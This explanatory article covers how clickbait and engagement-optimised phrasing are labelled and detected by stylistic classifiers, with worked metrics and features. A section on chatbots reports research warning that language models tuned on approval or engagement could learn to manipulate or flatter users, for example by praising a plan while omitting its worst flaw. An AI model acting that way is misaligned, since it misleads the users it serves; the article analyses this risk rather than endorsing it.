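# Detecting manipulative, engagement-optimised phrasing in text: how stylistic classifiers work and where they fail

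## What engagement-optimised phrasing is and what a stylistic classifier does

Engagement-optimised phrasing is wording chosen because it makes people click, reply or stay, whether or not it informs them. Its best-known form is clickbait, a headline or post worded to draw clicks at the expense of informing the reader. A stylistic classifier is a computer model that estimates, from a text's wording alone, whether the text belongs to a class such as clickbait. It learns to do this from examples that people have labelled. Researchers have built such classifiers for headlines and social media posts since about 2016, often with good results on the texts they chose. It is less clear whether the same tool could flag manipulation in a chatbot's replies, because a text can mislead people without sounding like clickbait.

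### Two headlines for one story

*You Won't Believe What's in this Paper!*, Scott's linguistic study of clickbait, compares two headlines for the same news story. The headline for Google's search results, "Obama says gay marriage should be legal", gives the news. The headline for social media was "Now THIS is why I voted for Barack Obama". According to Scott, this tells readers only that someone voted for Obama and had a reason. Most readers would have assumed that already, and they have to click the link to learn the reason.

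The curiosity gap is the feeling of missing information that a text hints at but withholds. Loewenstein (1994), in *The psychology of curiosity*, described curiosity as a kind of deprivation that people feel when they notice a gap in what they know. He also noted that it is intense, short-lived, tied to impulsive behaviour and often ends in disappointment. This fits Scott's experience of clicking on "12 Mind-blowing Ways to Eat Polenta" and finding a dozen fairly ordinary recipes. Upworthy made its name with such headlines. Its co-founder Peter Koechley's rule for the gap was "Too vague, and nobody cares. Too specific, and nobody needs to click". He explained in 2012 that his staff wrote 25 headlines for every item and ran experiments to pick the winner.

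The usual grammatical device for opening the gap is forward reference, wording that points to something the reader will find only after clicking. Examples are "what happened next" and "this actor" when the headline never names the actor. Blom and Hansen (2015), in *Click Bait: Forward-Reference as Lure in Online News Headlines*, examined 100,000 headlines from ten Danish news sites and found that forward reference recurs in more commercial and more tabloid news.

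Scott's own count shows how strong a trace it leaves. In 16,000 headlines from sites with a reputation for clickbait, the demonstrative "this" was about thirty times as frequent as in 16,000 headlines from traditional news providers, while "those" showed no significant difference. That fits the explanation well, since "this" can point at the page behind the link and "those" usually points at something the reader already knows. (The comparison is between publishers, so some of the difference may be house style.)

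Engagement-optimised headlines often exaggerate as well as withhold information. In *The Clickbait Challenge 2017*, a report on a competition between clickbait detectors, Potthast and Hagen (2018) list exaggeration, as in "will blow your mind", alongside unnecessary omissions of detail.

A headline can be loud without being clickbait. Scott cites a Daily Mail headline that announces, with "WINS" in capitals, that JK Rowling has beaten a former assistant in court, and explains what the assistant bought with Rowling's credit card and why Rowling sued. It is noisy gossip, but Scott does not count it as clickbait because a reader who stops at the headline has all the key details.

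Oxford University Press, in *The Oxford Word of the Year 2025 is rage bait* (2025), defines rage bait, or outrage bait, as online content deliberately designed to provoke anger, typically to increase traffic or engagement. A complete, specific sentence can do that without withholding any information if it is insulting enough. A detector trained only to recognise missing information will therefore tend to miss rage bait, so its training data has to include examples of both kinds of phrasing.

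### From labelled headlines to a score

The simplest detector is a list of giveaway phrases, like the one in the browser plug-in Downworthy. *Stop Clickbait* (Chakraborty, Paranjape and colleagues, 2016) tested Downworthy's rules on 15,000 headlines, half of them clickbait. The rules sorted 76 percent correctly, compared with 93 percent for the paper's own trained classifier. The paper also points out that somebody has to keep updating a fixed list as writers invent new phrases.

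Supervised classification uses labelled examples instead of the list. People first label each text in a collection as clickbait or not, though they disagree more than one might expect. A program then turns each text into features, which are numbers that describe it. A stylistic classifier uses surface features, which are computed from the wording alone.

Suppose the builder counts four things: words, words in capitals (except "I"), demonstratives such as "this", and first-person pronouns. The social media headline about Obama becomes 9, 1, 1, 1 and the Google headline becomes 7, 0, 0, 0.

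Training searches for the weights that best separate the labelled classes. In an invented example, the trained model might add 0.1 for each word, 1 for each word in capitals, 2 for each demonstrative and 1 for each first-person pronoun, then subtract 3. The total is 1.9 for the social media headline and −2.3 for the Google headline. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−x), converts each total x to a score between 0 and 1, here about 0.87 and 0.09. The builder picks a threshold, such as 0.5, and the program flags every text that scores above it. Real systems use more features and often other algorithms, but they follow the same steps.

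The score itself is useful because clickbait varies in strength. Potthast and Hagen observe that every message with a link baits clicks to some extent, so they asked competitors to predict how strongly each message does so, from 0 to 1, and set no threshold for what counts as clickbait.

A model can do very well on its training texts by memorising their quirks, so the builder needs to test it on held-out texts, which are labelled but played no part in training. For the 2017 competition, the organisers released 19,538 Twitter posts for training and held back another 18,979. Competitors installed their software on a virtual machine, and the organisers' platform ran it on the hidden posts. Chakraborty and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation, which needs no separate test collection. They split their headlines into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until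 every part had served as the test. Both methods guard against memorisation, but not against an unrepresentative collection, because the test texts share its flaws.

### Counting the errors

A confusion matrix compares the true labels of the test texts with the classifier's decisions. Here is an invented example for 1,000 held-out headlines, 200 of which are clickbait.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
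|---|---|---|
| Clickbait (200) | 180 | 20 |
| Not clickbait (800) | 120 | 680 |

The usual measures follow from these four numbers:

- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct: (180 + 680) / 1,000 = 0.86.
- Precision is the share of flagged headlines that really are clickbait: 180 / 300 = 0.60.
- Recall is the share of the clickbait that the classifier flags: 180 / 200 = 0.90.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless headlines that it flags: 120 / 800 = 0.15.
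- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.60 × 0.90 / (0.60 + 0.90) = 0.72. It stays low if either of the two is low.

Accuracy is the measure people quote most readily, but it can be nearly useless. A program that never flags anything would score 0.80 on this test, because 800 of the headlines are harmless. One entry in the 2017 competition came close to doing this. It found about 1 percent of the clickbait and still reached an accuracy of 0.76, though its F1 was 0.02. The best entry had an accuracy of 0.86 and an F1 of 0.68, so the two programs differed far more in F1 than in accuracy.

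Unlike the other five measures, AUC ("area under the curve") does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen clickbait headline scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The example contains 200 × 800 = 160,000 such pairs. Since a flagged headline always scores higher than an unflagged one, the matrix shows that at least 180 × 680 = 122,400 pairs are in the right order and at least 20 × 120 = 2,400 are in the wrong order. The AUC must therefore lie between 0.765 and 0.985, but calculating it exactly requires the individual scores.

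On their 2016 data, Chakraborty and colleagues reported a precision of 0.95, a recall of 0.90 and an AUC of 0.97. These results are strong, but the test headlines came from the same small set of sites as the training examples.

### Style is in the wording, manipulation is not

In one invented example, a food inspector posts, "DO NOT EAT THIS SPINACH!!! It carries listeria and it can KILL you." The batch is contaminated. In another, the seller of a sleeping aid writes, "In our trial, 90 percent of people who took the supplement slept better within a month." This is also true, but the seller leaves out that 90 percent of the people on dummy pills slept better too.

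A clickbait detector could easily flag the inspector's post because it has capitals, a row of exclamation marks, and the words "this" and "you". Yet the post is honest, and acting on it is in the reader's interest. The seller's sentence reads like a clinic leaflet and would get past the detector, although its whole purpose is to leave buyers with a false belief.

If only 30 percent of the people on dummy pills had slept better, the same sentence from the seller would be a reasonable, if incomplete, summary of a good result. A program whose only input is the sentence must give the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. Neither more training data nor a more capable model would fix this unless the program also had the result for the dummy pills.

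Bait style is a property of wording, so readers can identify it by looking at the text. Whether a text is manipulative depends on how it relates to the facts, the speaker's aim and the reader's interests. Semantic manipulation, which works through what a text claims, omits or implies, can come in any style.

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most accounts into influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure. It raises the worry that even accurate information may manipulate through the choice of what to present. It also describes evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear of a 90 percent survival rate than when they hear of a 10 percent fatality rate, although the two phrases are equally sober and state the same fact. Making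 someone feel guilty about a plan is a standard manipulative tactic, according to the entry, but may not be manipulation if the plan is seriously immoral, so the same words could be manipulative in one case and not in another.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar account from computer science. It describes manipulation along four axes, none of which word counts measure: whether the system has an incentive to change people, whether it acts with intent, how unaware people are of the influence, and whether it harms them.

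The distinction is not sharp. Whether a headline is clickbait depends partly on how it relates to the article, since readers can't know that it overpromises without opening the article. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips as manipulative tactics that are hardly hidden, and in writing these may well have stock phrases that a classifier could learn. Style can therefore be evidence of manipulation wherever the two tend to occur together. How often they do is an empirical question, and an accuracy of 93 percent on headlines does not measure it.

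### Why the question now reaches chatbots

A chatbot's reply usually has no link to click, but the incentive remains because developers can train or tune a language model on measures of how people respond to it, such as approval ratings or continued use. Carroll and colleagues warned in 2023 that a system optimised on approval, clicks or watch time could raise its score through manipulation, even if its designers did not intend it. Their argument was conceptual, and they noted that an incentive does not guarantee that a system will act on it. They also expected the opportunities for manipulation to grow when a system optimises over many steps, as it might over a long conversation. Language models can also pick up manipulative habits by imitating the internet text in their training data.

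A chatbot's aim is harder to establish than a headline writer's. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), an analysis of chatbots under the European Union's AI law, suggests attributing an aim to the system based on its designers' intentions, the product's purpose, the user's intentions or the foreseeable effects. All of this evidence lies outside the reply. A model that gushes over a user's business plan may earn the same approval as one that assesses the plan calmly but leaves out its worst flaw, and only the gushing is likely to show up in a count of words and exclamation marks.

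## Deciding what counts and labelling examples

The builder of a classifier has to decide what the labels mean before anyone can label examples. Potthast, Gollub and colleagues (2018), in *Crowdsourcing a Large Corpus of Clickbait on Twitter*, reviewed thousands of examples without finding a property that a message must have to be clickbait. They instead set out four possible definitions: messages optimised for clicks, messages whose writers intend to lure as many people as possible, messages that manipulate readers into clicking, and messages that some readers perceive as bait. They chose readers' perception because labellers can report what they perceive but can hardly prove what a journalist intended. They acknowledge that this definition misses bait that works without readers noticing it.

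### The labeller's choices

A labeller needs to know whether the criterion is withheld information or exaggeration, because a headline can have one without the other. *Te Ahorré Un Click* (Mordecki, Moncecchi and Couto, 2025), a study of Spanish-language news, gives an example of each. One headline reports that the Argentine actress Leticia Brédice called her boyfriend a "thief" and a "bad person". It is sensational but complete, like the Daily Mail headline about JK Rowling. Another headline is a question about what Evo Morales wrote in the letter announcing his "forced resignation" as president of Bolivia. The subject is serious and the wording sober, but the headline leaves out what the letter said.

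Labellers can judge a headline alone or together with its article. In *What Makes You CLIC*, a study of Croatian news, Anđelić, Šipek and colleagues (2025) showed labellers only the headlines, because that is often all readers see. They concede that this can mislabel sensational but accurate headlines. Providing the article helps only if labellers read it. In *Machine Learning Based Detection of Clickbait Posts in Social Media*, Cao, Le and colleagues (2017) point out that the workers who labelled Potthast and colleagues' Twitter collection had a link to each article but did not have to open it. They also found posts labelled as clickbait that matched their articles, such as "How meditation is transforming American schools".

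The label can be a yes or no, or a grade. To compare the two, Potthast and colleagues collected ten judgements on each of 2,992 tweets. On a yes/no scale, an average of 85 percent of workers chose the majority answer. On a four-point scale this fell to 63 percent, but it rose to 84 percent when the researchers merged the lower two grades and the upper two. The finer scale therefore lost them almost no agreement, since they could convert the grades to yes or no afterwards.

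Labelling whole publishers takes much less work than labelling single texts, but few publishers post only clickbait or none at all. Potthast and colleagues found in earlier work that nearly 25 percent of tweets from the 20 most retweeted news publishers were clickbait, and they confirmed this with a larger collection. Mordecki and colleagues add that publishers differ in topic and house style, so a model trained on publisher labels can score very well without learning much about clickbait.

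### Two collections built in opposite ways

Chakraborty and colleagues relied heavily on publishers' reputations for the 15,000 headlines behind their 2016 classifier. They took the non-clickbait examples from a set of 18,513 articles on Wikinews, where volunteers write the news, check each other's stories and follow a style guide for headlines. They treated every Wikinews headline as non-clickbait without asking anyone to label it.

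To find clickbait, the researchers collected 8,069 articles in September 2015 from BuzzFeed, Upworthy, ViralNova, Scoopwhoop and ViralStories. Six volunteers labelled the headlines, at least three per headline, and a majority marked 7,623 as clickbait. The exceptions included most headlines from BuzzFeed's news section, which reads like traditional news. The researchers then randomly selected 7,500 clickbait and 7,500 non-clickbait headlines.

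Potthast and colleagues built the Webis Clickbait Corpus 2017, used in that year's competition, from the tweets of 27 of the most retweeted English-language news publishers, including the New York Times, CNN and BuzzFeed. They recorded 459,541 usable tweets between December 2016 and April 2017, then sampled at most ten per publisher per day, which left 38,517. The daily limit kept the busiest publishers from dominating the sample, and the five-month period did the same for individual news stories.

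Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then rated every tweet as not, slightly, considerably or heavily clickbaiting. Each tweet got five ratings, at one cent each. The instructions quoted several everyday definitions of clickbait and showed two examples of each kind. After early trials, the researchers added a warning that gossip is not clickbait merely because it is irrelevant. In every batch of ten, they also hid two check tweets on which earlier workers had all agreed. They rejected 35.9 percent of the submitted work and had other workers redo it.

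*Clickbait Detection in Tweets Using Self-attentive Network* (2017), which describes the winning competition entry, gives the values of the four answers as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A tweet's clickbait strength is the mean of its five ratings. For the yes/no class, a tweet counts as clickbait if its most common answer is "considerably" or "heavily".

A post's mean rating and its class can conflict. Three ratings of "slightly" and two of "heavily" average 0.6, but the class is non-clickbait. Three ratings of "considerably" and two of "not" average 0.4, but the class is clickbait. This probably explains a pattern that puzzled Cao and colleagues, who found clickbait posts with means as low as 0.39 and non-clickbait posts with means as high as 0.59.

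### Why the labellers agreed in one case and not the other

Fleiss' kappa measures how far several labellers agree beyond what chance would produce. If P is the probability that two labellers give the same text the same label, and C is the probability that they would do so by chance, then

κ = (P − C) / (1 − C).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level. Chakraborty and colleagues' volunteers reached 0.79. The Webis workers reached 0.21 on the four-point scale and 0.36 after the researchers merged the grades into two classes.

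About a quarter of the Webis tweets are clickbait. If individual ratings split in the same proportion, two workers would agree by chance on 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5 percent of tweets, and a kappa of 0.36 means that they agreed on about 76 percent. But when one worker called a tweet clickbait, the probability that another did too was only about 0.25 + 0.36 × 0.75 = 0.52.

The main reason for the difference is probably the choice of texts. A ViralNova headline is rarely borderline, and the ordinary news on BuzzFeed was easy to recognise as an exception. Mainstream publishers' tweets include many more mild cases, such as vague text beside a photograph that partly gives away the answer. Potthast and colleagues quote Agrawal, who attributed his high kappa of 0.84 to his headlines already being in well-defined categories. He had collected them from Reddit forums devoted either to news or to exposing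 clickbait. Potthast and colleagues also suspect that labellers in such projects could see where the headlines came from.

Fleiss' kappa gives a disagreement between "slightly" and "considerably" the same weight as one between "not" and "heavily", which helps explain why merging the grades raised kappa from 0.21 to 0.36.

A lack of expertise does not seem to be the problem. Potthast and colleagues had a few trained experts label an earlier, smaller collection of tweets, and the experts' kappa was 0.35.

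Agreement varies a good deal in other projects. Anđelić and colleagues sampled Croatian outlets broadly, had five volunteers judge each headline and got 0.53. Three linguistics graduates labelled Bangla news for *BanglaBait* (2023) and reached 0.62, while *YTClickbait21K* (2026) reports an average of 0.65 between pairs of labellers for YouTube videos. *BanClickThumb* (2026), which covers Bengali YouTube videos, reports 0.83 to 0.93 from a project that monitored its labellers continuously and settled disagreements through structured discussion. These projects also differ in language, medium and the share of clickbait, all of which can affect kappa, so comparing them cannot show how much the labelling procedure matters. Discussion can raise agreement, but a kappa calculated afterwards would be a poor measure of how often people agree when they judge alone.

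### What weak agreement does to a test score

Suppose 60 percent of all possible workers would call a certain tweet clickbait. If five workers chosen at random vote on it, the probability of a clickbait majority is about 68 percent. In the other 32 percent of cases, the official label is "not clickbait". A detector that estimated the 60 percent figure exactly and always answered "clickbait" would therefore be marked wrong on nearly a third of such tweets, purely because of which workers were chosen.

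Something like this happened in the Webis data. Cao and colleagues found that the post about meditation in schools appears twice, with the same text and the same article, and that its mean rating is 0.6 in one case and 0.8 in the other. They also looked at their own model's mistakes, and about 48 percent were on posts with mean ratings between 0.33 and 0.66. (How telling this is depends on how many posts fall in that range altogether, which they do not report.)

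Low agreement thus limits the score any detector is likely to reach, and the limit differs between collections. The winning entry's F1 of 0.68 on the Webis tweets therefore can't be compared directly with Chakraborty and colleagues' accuracy of 93 percent. Because the Webis labels come from the votes of five people who often disagree, 0.68 may be closer to the best possible result than it looks.

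### A narrower definition, applied strictly

Mordecki and colleagues tried to prevent this disagreement by defining clickbait as a technique for writing headlines and teasers that deliberately omits part of the information to raise curiosity and entice readers to click. Under this definition, sensational wording alone is not enough, and it does not matter whether the article supplies the missing information. A headline that says "find out here" instead of giving the price of the dollar is clickbait even if the article gives the price at once.

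Labellers cannot observe whether an omission was deliberate, so the working rule drops that requirement. A text counts as clickbait if it arouses curiosity and entices users to click by omitting information that is not obvious from the context. Most of the labelling guide is about what "obvious" means, which labellers judge by imagining the publication's average reader on the day of publication. Under the guide, a headline about an unspecified "Donald Trump family scandal" is clickbait, but one about Andrew Cuomo resigning as governor of New York amid "the sexual harassment scandal" is not, because the intended readers already knew which scandal that was.

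Two headlines about coronavirus show how fine the distinctions get. One, from June 2020, says that a golfer tested positive during a PGA Tour tournament. It leaves out the golfer's name but is not clickbait, because this was the first such case and the event itself was the news. The other, from that November, says that a Real Madrid player tested positive before a match against Inter. It is clickbait, because matches were going ahead regardless by then and readers needed to know which player would miss the game. For some headlines, such as one about an NBA game postponed because of a single unnamed case, the guide has no principled answer and simply labels them as not clickbait.

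They applied these rules to 3,500 tweets, posted between October 2020 and October 2021 by 18 well-known outlets from 12 Spanish-speaking countries and international media. Three people first labelled 100 tweets and discussed their differences, to make sure they understood the criteria the same way. They then labelled every tweet independently, and the majority decided. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.825. The published test scores imply that about 30 percent of the tweets were clickbait, so if one labeller called a tweet clickbait, another would agree roughly 88 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the Webis workers.

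This is a large improvement, but two of the three labellers were authors of the study, so the result shows only that people who know the rules very well can apply them consistently. Outsiders working from the written guide might be less consistent, and ordinary readers might not feel a curiosity gap everywhere the labellers marked one.

The best classifier, a Spanish-language model called Beto that the team trained further on these labels, reached an F1 of 0.84. Flagging every text with a question mark had a precision of 0.93 but found only 26 percent of the clickbait. GPT-4, OpenAI's model from 2023, scored an F1 of 0.37, but the prompt only asked whether the headline was clickbait and left out the researchers' new definition. That score is therefore weak evidence of how well a current model would do with the full guide.

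The classifiers also had less information than the labellers. They received the text of the tweet and headline but not the date or the name of the outlet, so they lacked the context that distinguishes the golfer headline from the Real Madrid one.

### Labelling the tactic

A builder can label both withheld information and exaggeration. *An Interpretable Benchmark for Clickbait Detection and Tactic Attribution* (Nofar, Portal and colleagues, 2025) lists ten tactics, including curiosity gaps, exaggeration, emotional triggers, vague references, direct appeals to the reader and provocative questions. A text can have several of these labels. In principle, someone who objects to withheld information but tolerates exaggeration could flag only the tactics that matter to them.

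Nofar and colleagues took real news headlines and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite them using one or more named tactics. The tactics named in the prompt became the labels, so people did not assign them. This method is quick and gives every example an explanation, but it assumes that the model applied the requested tactics and changed nothing else.

One of the paper's examples casts doubt on that. The original headline is "Meta AI spending plans cause share price slump", and the version labelled "Curiosity Gap" is "Why Did Meta's Huge AI Bet Send Its Stock Tumbling Overnight?" Readers still learn from the new headline that Meta's spending on AI brought its shares down, so it withholds very little. It is also a provocative question, and "Huge" and "Tumbling Overnight" are exaggerations, but neither tactic is on the label. Human labellers would need to check a sample before anyone could trust the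 tactic labels, and Nofar and colleagues do not report such a check.

Their scores also need careful interpretation. BERT, an older language model they trained on the task, detected clickbait with an F1 of 0.91, while GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 0.40 and 0.47 without such training. But BERT's accuracy, precision and recall are consistent only if about half of its test headlines were clickbait, whereas the other models' figures imply a share of between 11 and 16 percent. If these are ordinary scores for the clickbait class, the models were not tested on the same data, and high precision and F1 are harder to achieve when clickbait is rare. BERT may also have learned to recognise GPT-4o's prose, because GPT-4o wrote all the clickbait and newsrooms wrote all the harmless headlines.

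### Noise or a real difference between readers

Even people who agree that a headline is clickbait may want different things done about it. Chakraborty and colleagues asked 12 regular news readers to mark which of 200 clickbait headlines they would click and which they would like to block. They compared each pair of readers with the Jaccard coefficient, the number of headlines both readers marked divided by the number at least one of them marked, which ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical choices. If two readers each block 40 headlines and have 10 in common, the coefficient is 10 / 70 = 0.14. The averages in the survey were 0.15 for blocking and 0.13 for clicking.

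These figures show that readers' choices overlapped little, but not whether they overlapped more than they would by chance, because the paper does not report how many headlines each reader marked. If every reader had blocked 52 of the 200 headlines at random, the average would still be about 0.15. If every reader had blocked only 20, chance would give about 0.05, and an average of 0.15 would show some shared taste.

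It also measured readers' preferences, not their judgements about what clickbait is. One reader might block "Can You Guess The Hogwarts House Of These Harry Potter Characters?" because Harry Potter bores them or because "Can You Guess" irritates them. Another might recognise the same bait and still look forward to the quiz. Chakraborty and colleagues concluded that one filter would not suit everybody, and they trained a separate blocking model for each reader.

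Disagreement over the label itself can have several causes. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a model from survey research that treats a label as the true answer plus an error, and split the error into three parts:

error = difficulty of the text + the labeller's stable tendency + a momentary slip.

Labels can vary because an example is difficult for everyone, such as a headline about an unnamed golfer. They can also vary because a labeller has a stable tendency, such as regarding every question as bait, or makes a slip, such as hitting the wrong button when tired. Asking the same people to label the examples again helps to separate tendencies from slips, because only a tendency should persist. Chew and colleagues also allow for tasks with no shared true answer, where each labeller has their own. They tested the approach on judgements of whether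 one sentence follows from another, and found evidence for every source of variation they had proposed.

Nobody seems to have run this analysis on clickbait, but the existing results give some clues. Carelessness was clearly common on Mechanical Turk, given how much work Potthast and colleagues rejected. But the ratings that passed their checks agreed as closely as those of the trained experts, so slips are unlikely to explain most of the remaining disagreement. Careful workers can also disagree without making an error if they use different definitions. The high agreement on the Spanish tweets suggests that this explains much of the disagreement, although the tweets were different as well.

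Something similar may hold for judgements of chatbots. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a review of research on disagreement between labellers, cites an analysis of two datasets of human preferences used to train language models. Labellers disagreed on more than 30 percent of the examples, and the analysis attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure error.

How to handle disagreement between annotators depends on what the detector is for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) distinguishes descriptive labelling, which records what different people believe, from prescriptive labelling, which asks everyone to apply one stated rule. The Webis corpus is mostly descriptive and the Spanish one is prescriptive. If a platform wants to enforce a written policy against withholding information, it needs prescriptive labels, and disagreement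 is a sign that the rule is unclear or that someone has misapplied it. If it wants to know how many of its readers will feel baited, it needs descriptive labels, and a majority vote would discard disagreement that is part of the answer.

A builder cannot rely on the classifier to identify contested examples later. Anđelić and colleagues found that the headlines their labellers disagreed on were not particularly the ones their model had difficulty classifying. This is a good reason to keep every individual vote, as Mordecki and colleagues did in their published data. The winning entry in the 2017 competition used such votes directly. It predicted the share of workers who would choose each of the four answers, then calculated both the strength score and the yes/no class from those shares.

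## Turning text into features and training the classifier

Once the examples have labels, the builder chooses which numbers will represent each text. Chakraborty and colleagues chose their features by measuring where their clickbait headlines differed from their Wikinews headlines. These features cover sentence structure, word patterns, bait vocabulary, and n-grams (short sequences of words or grammatical labels).

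### Sentence structure

Traditional news headlines leave out most of the small words, which readers supply themselves. Almost every word in "Visa deal or no migrant deal, Turkey warns EU" carries content. Clickbait headlines are more often complete sentences. One has a clause about a drunk driver killing the person's husband and baby between "A 22-Year-Old" and "Has Posted A Gut-Wrenching Facebook Plea".

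The share of stop words measures this difference directly. Stop words are the most common words in a language, such as "the", "is" and "you". Chakraborty and colleagues found that stop words made up 45 percent of the words in clickbait headlines and 18 percent in other headlines. On a typical stop-word list, six of the nine words in "Now THIS is why I voted for Barack Obama" are stop words, compared with two of the seven in "Obama says gay marriage should be legal".

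Three other measures reflect the same habit. Clickbait headlines averaged 10 words, compared with 7 for news headlines, but their words were shorter, averaging 4.5 characters compared with 6. A program called a dependency parser can identify which words are grammatically linked, and clickbait tended to put more words between them. In the headline about the drunk driver, 11 words separate the subject, "22-Year-Old", from its verb, "Posted".

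These features detect fully written-out, conversational English, which BuzzFeed used and Wikinews did not, rather than the lure itself. For example, the invented headline "We asked the council if it will close the library, and it said no" withholds nothing important, yet 9 of its 14 words are stop words.

### Word patterns and bait vocabulary

The word-pattern family has three measures: whether the headline begins with a number, as in "15 Things That Happen When Your Best Friend Is Obsessed With FIFA", whether it has unusual punctuation such as "!?" or "!!!", and how many contractions it has. Contractions such as "you'll" and "they're" appeared in nearly 22 percent of the clickbait headlines and 0.6 percent of the others. In a collection that is half clickbait, about 97 percent of the headlines with a contraction would therefore be clickbait. But a detector that used only this cue would miss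 the 78 percent of clickbait that has no contraction.

For bait vocabulary, Chakraborty and colleagues recorded whether a headline contained hyperbolic words, internet slang such as "LOL", or a phrase from a list that included "Will Blow Your Mind". They compiled the list by hand from their clickbait headlines and added Downworthy's phrases. They counted words as hyperbolic if a sentiment tool rated them very positive. These words included "gut-wrenching", so the measure seems to pick up intensity more than cheerfulness. The researchers also checked for determiners such as "these", "which" and "my", which writers can use for forward reference.

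The last vocabulary measure is how often headlines repeat the same grammatical subjects, which clickbait does far more than news. About 62 percent of the clickbait headlines contained one of the 40 most common clickbait subjects, such as "I", "you", "dog" and "guys", while only 16 percent of the news headlines contained one of the 40 most common news subjects, such as "court", "police" and "earthquake".

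The researchers turned the subject into a number with naive Bayes, which compares how often a word occurs in each class. If "dog" were the subject of 1 percent of clickbait headlines and 0.05 percent of news headlines, the ratio would be 20. In a collection with equal numbers of each, the odds would then be 20 to 1 that a headline about a dog is clickbait. This ratio measures topic at least as much as style, though either kind of headline can be about a dog or an earthquake.

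### N-grams

A word n-gram is a sequence of n neighbouring words. "Can we guess your" and "what happens when" are typical of clickbait, and "dies at age" and "found guilty of" are typical of news. Clickbait writers reuse templates, so their headlines repeat the same n-grams more often than news headlines, which vary with the events. Chakraborty and colleagues extracted all sequences of up to four words and found that about 65 percent of the clickbait headlines contained one of the most frequent 0.05 percent of clickbait n-grams. The equivalent figure for news headlines was 19 percent.

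A program can also replace each word with its part of speech and look for sequences of those labels, which captures grammar without topic. News headlines contained more proper nouns and more verbs in forms like "warns", while clickbait had more adverbs, pronouns and verbs in the simple past. The software that assigns the labels made mistakes on headlines that capitalise every word, so the researchers first identified real names and put all the other words in lower case. Anyone who also wants to count capitals has to do so before changing the words to lower case.

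Syntactic n-grams follow grammatical links instead of word order. One syntactic n-gram matches both the quiz headline "Which Disney Song Are You Based On Your Zodiac Sign" and another of the same form about a witch and a birth month, because both contain the pattern "Which … Based". A fixed list of phrases could match both only if it allowed a gap in the right place.

The number of possible n-grams is very large, so the researchers discarded the rare ones. A sequence cannot occur more often than a shorter one it contains, so if "can we guess" is rare, the program can skip "can we guess your" and every other longer sequence that contains it. The researchers then trained a naive Bayes classifier for each kind of n-gram. The classifier multiplies the ratios for all the n-grams in a headline as if they were independent. If one n-gram is 40 times as common in clickbait as in news and another is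 10 times as common, the result is 400. Neighbouring n-grams share words, so the product exaggerates the evidence, but it can still rank headlines well.

The main classifier received only the three resulting scores, not thousands of separate n-grams. (The paper gives the total number of features as 14, although its descriptions add up to 15.)

### How the classifiers reach a decision

Chakraborty and colleagues compared three kinds of classifier. Their best was a support vector machine, which treats a headline's features as coordinates, so that each headline is a point in a space with one dimension per feature. With the radial basis function kernel they chose, a new headline's score depends on how close it is to training headlines of each class:

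score = b + Σ wᵢ × e^(−γdᵢ²)

Here dᵢ is the distance to training headline i, and wᵢ is that headline's weight, which is positive for clickbait and negative for news. The constant γ controls how quickly influence fades with distance, and b shifts the total up or down. The program labels the headline clickbait if the score is above zero.

Suppose only two training headlines have nonzero weights, a clickbait example with weight 1 and a news example with weight −1, and let γ = 1 and b = 0. If the new headline is 0.5 away from the clickbait example and 1.5 away from the news example, its score is e^(−0.25) − e^(−2.25) = 0.78 − 0.11 = 0.67. The score is positive, so the classifier labels the headline as clickbait.

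Training chooses the weights so that the boundary leaves as wide a gap as possible between the classes, with a penalty for headlines that fall inside the gap or on the wrong side. Most training headlines end up with a weight of zero. The rest, called support vectors, lie near the boundary or on the wrong side of it. Because the method depends on distance, the builder has to put the features on similar scales before training. Otherwise a difference of five words in length would outweigh a difference of 0.3 in the share of stop words.

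A decision tree instead classifies a headline through a series of yes/no tests. One test might check whether more than a third of the words are stop words and, if so, the next might check whether the headline begins with a number. At each step, training picks the feature and cut-off that best separate the classes. A single tree can easily fit chance patterns in its training data. A random forest reduces this problem by training many trees and combining their votes. Each tree is trained on a random sample of the headlines, and each test is chosen from a random subset of the features.

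XGBoost, a program common in recent work on clickbait, also combines trees but builds them one after another, each to correct the errors left by the previous ones. If three trees add 0.8, −0.3 and 0.4 for a headline, the total is 0.9, and the formula 1/(1 + e^−x) converts this to a score of 0.71.

Decision trees can handle combinations of features that a weighted sum misses. For example, a number at the start of a headline may suggest a listicle if the next word is "Things" and a death toll if it is "killed".

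### What each family contributes

Chakraborty and colleagues trained their classifiers on one family of features at a time, then on all of them together, to see how much each family adds. The scores come from ten-fold cross-validation, and the last row shows Downworthy's phrase list for comparison.

| Features | SVM accuracy | SVM precision | SVM recall | Random forest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
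| Sentence structure | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Word patterns | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Bait vocabulary | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| N-grams | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| All features | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Downworthy's phrase list | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.72 | n/a |

Sentence structure alone did about as well as the phrase list, although it includes no bait phrases. The feature families also overlap a good deal. With n-grams alone, the classifier misclassified 11 percent of the headlines, and adding all the other features reduced this to 7 percent. The type of classifier made less difference than the features, and a single decision tree using all of them still reached 0.90.

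Word patterns perform surprisingly well. Contractions occur in only 22 percent of the clickbait, so leading numbers and odd punctuation must account for most of the recall of 0.83, but the paper does not report how often either occurs.

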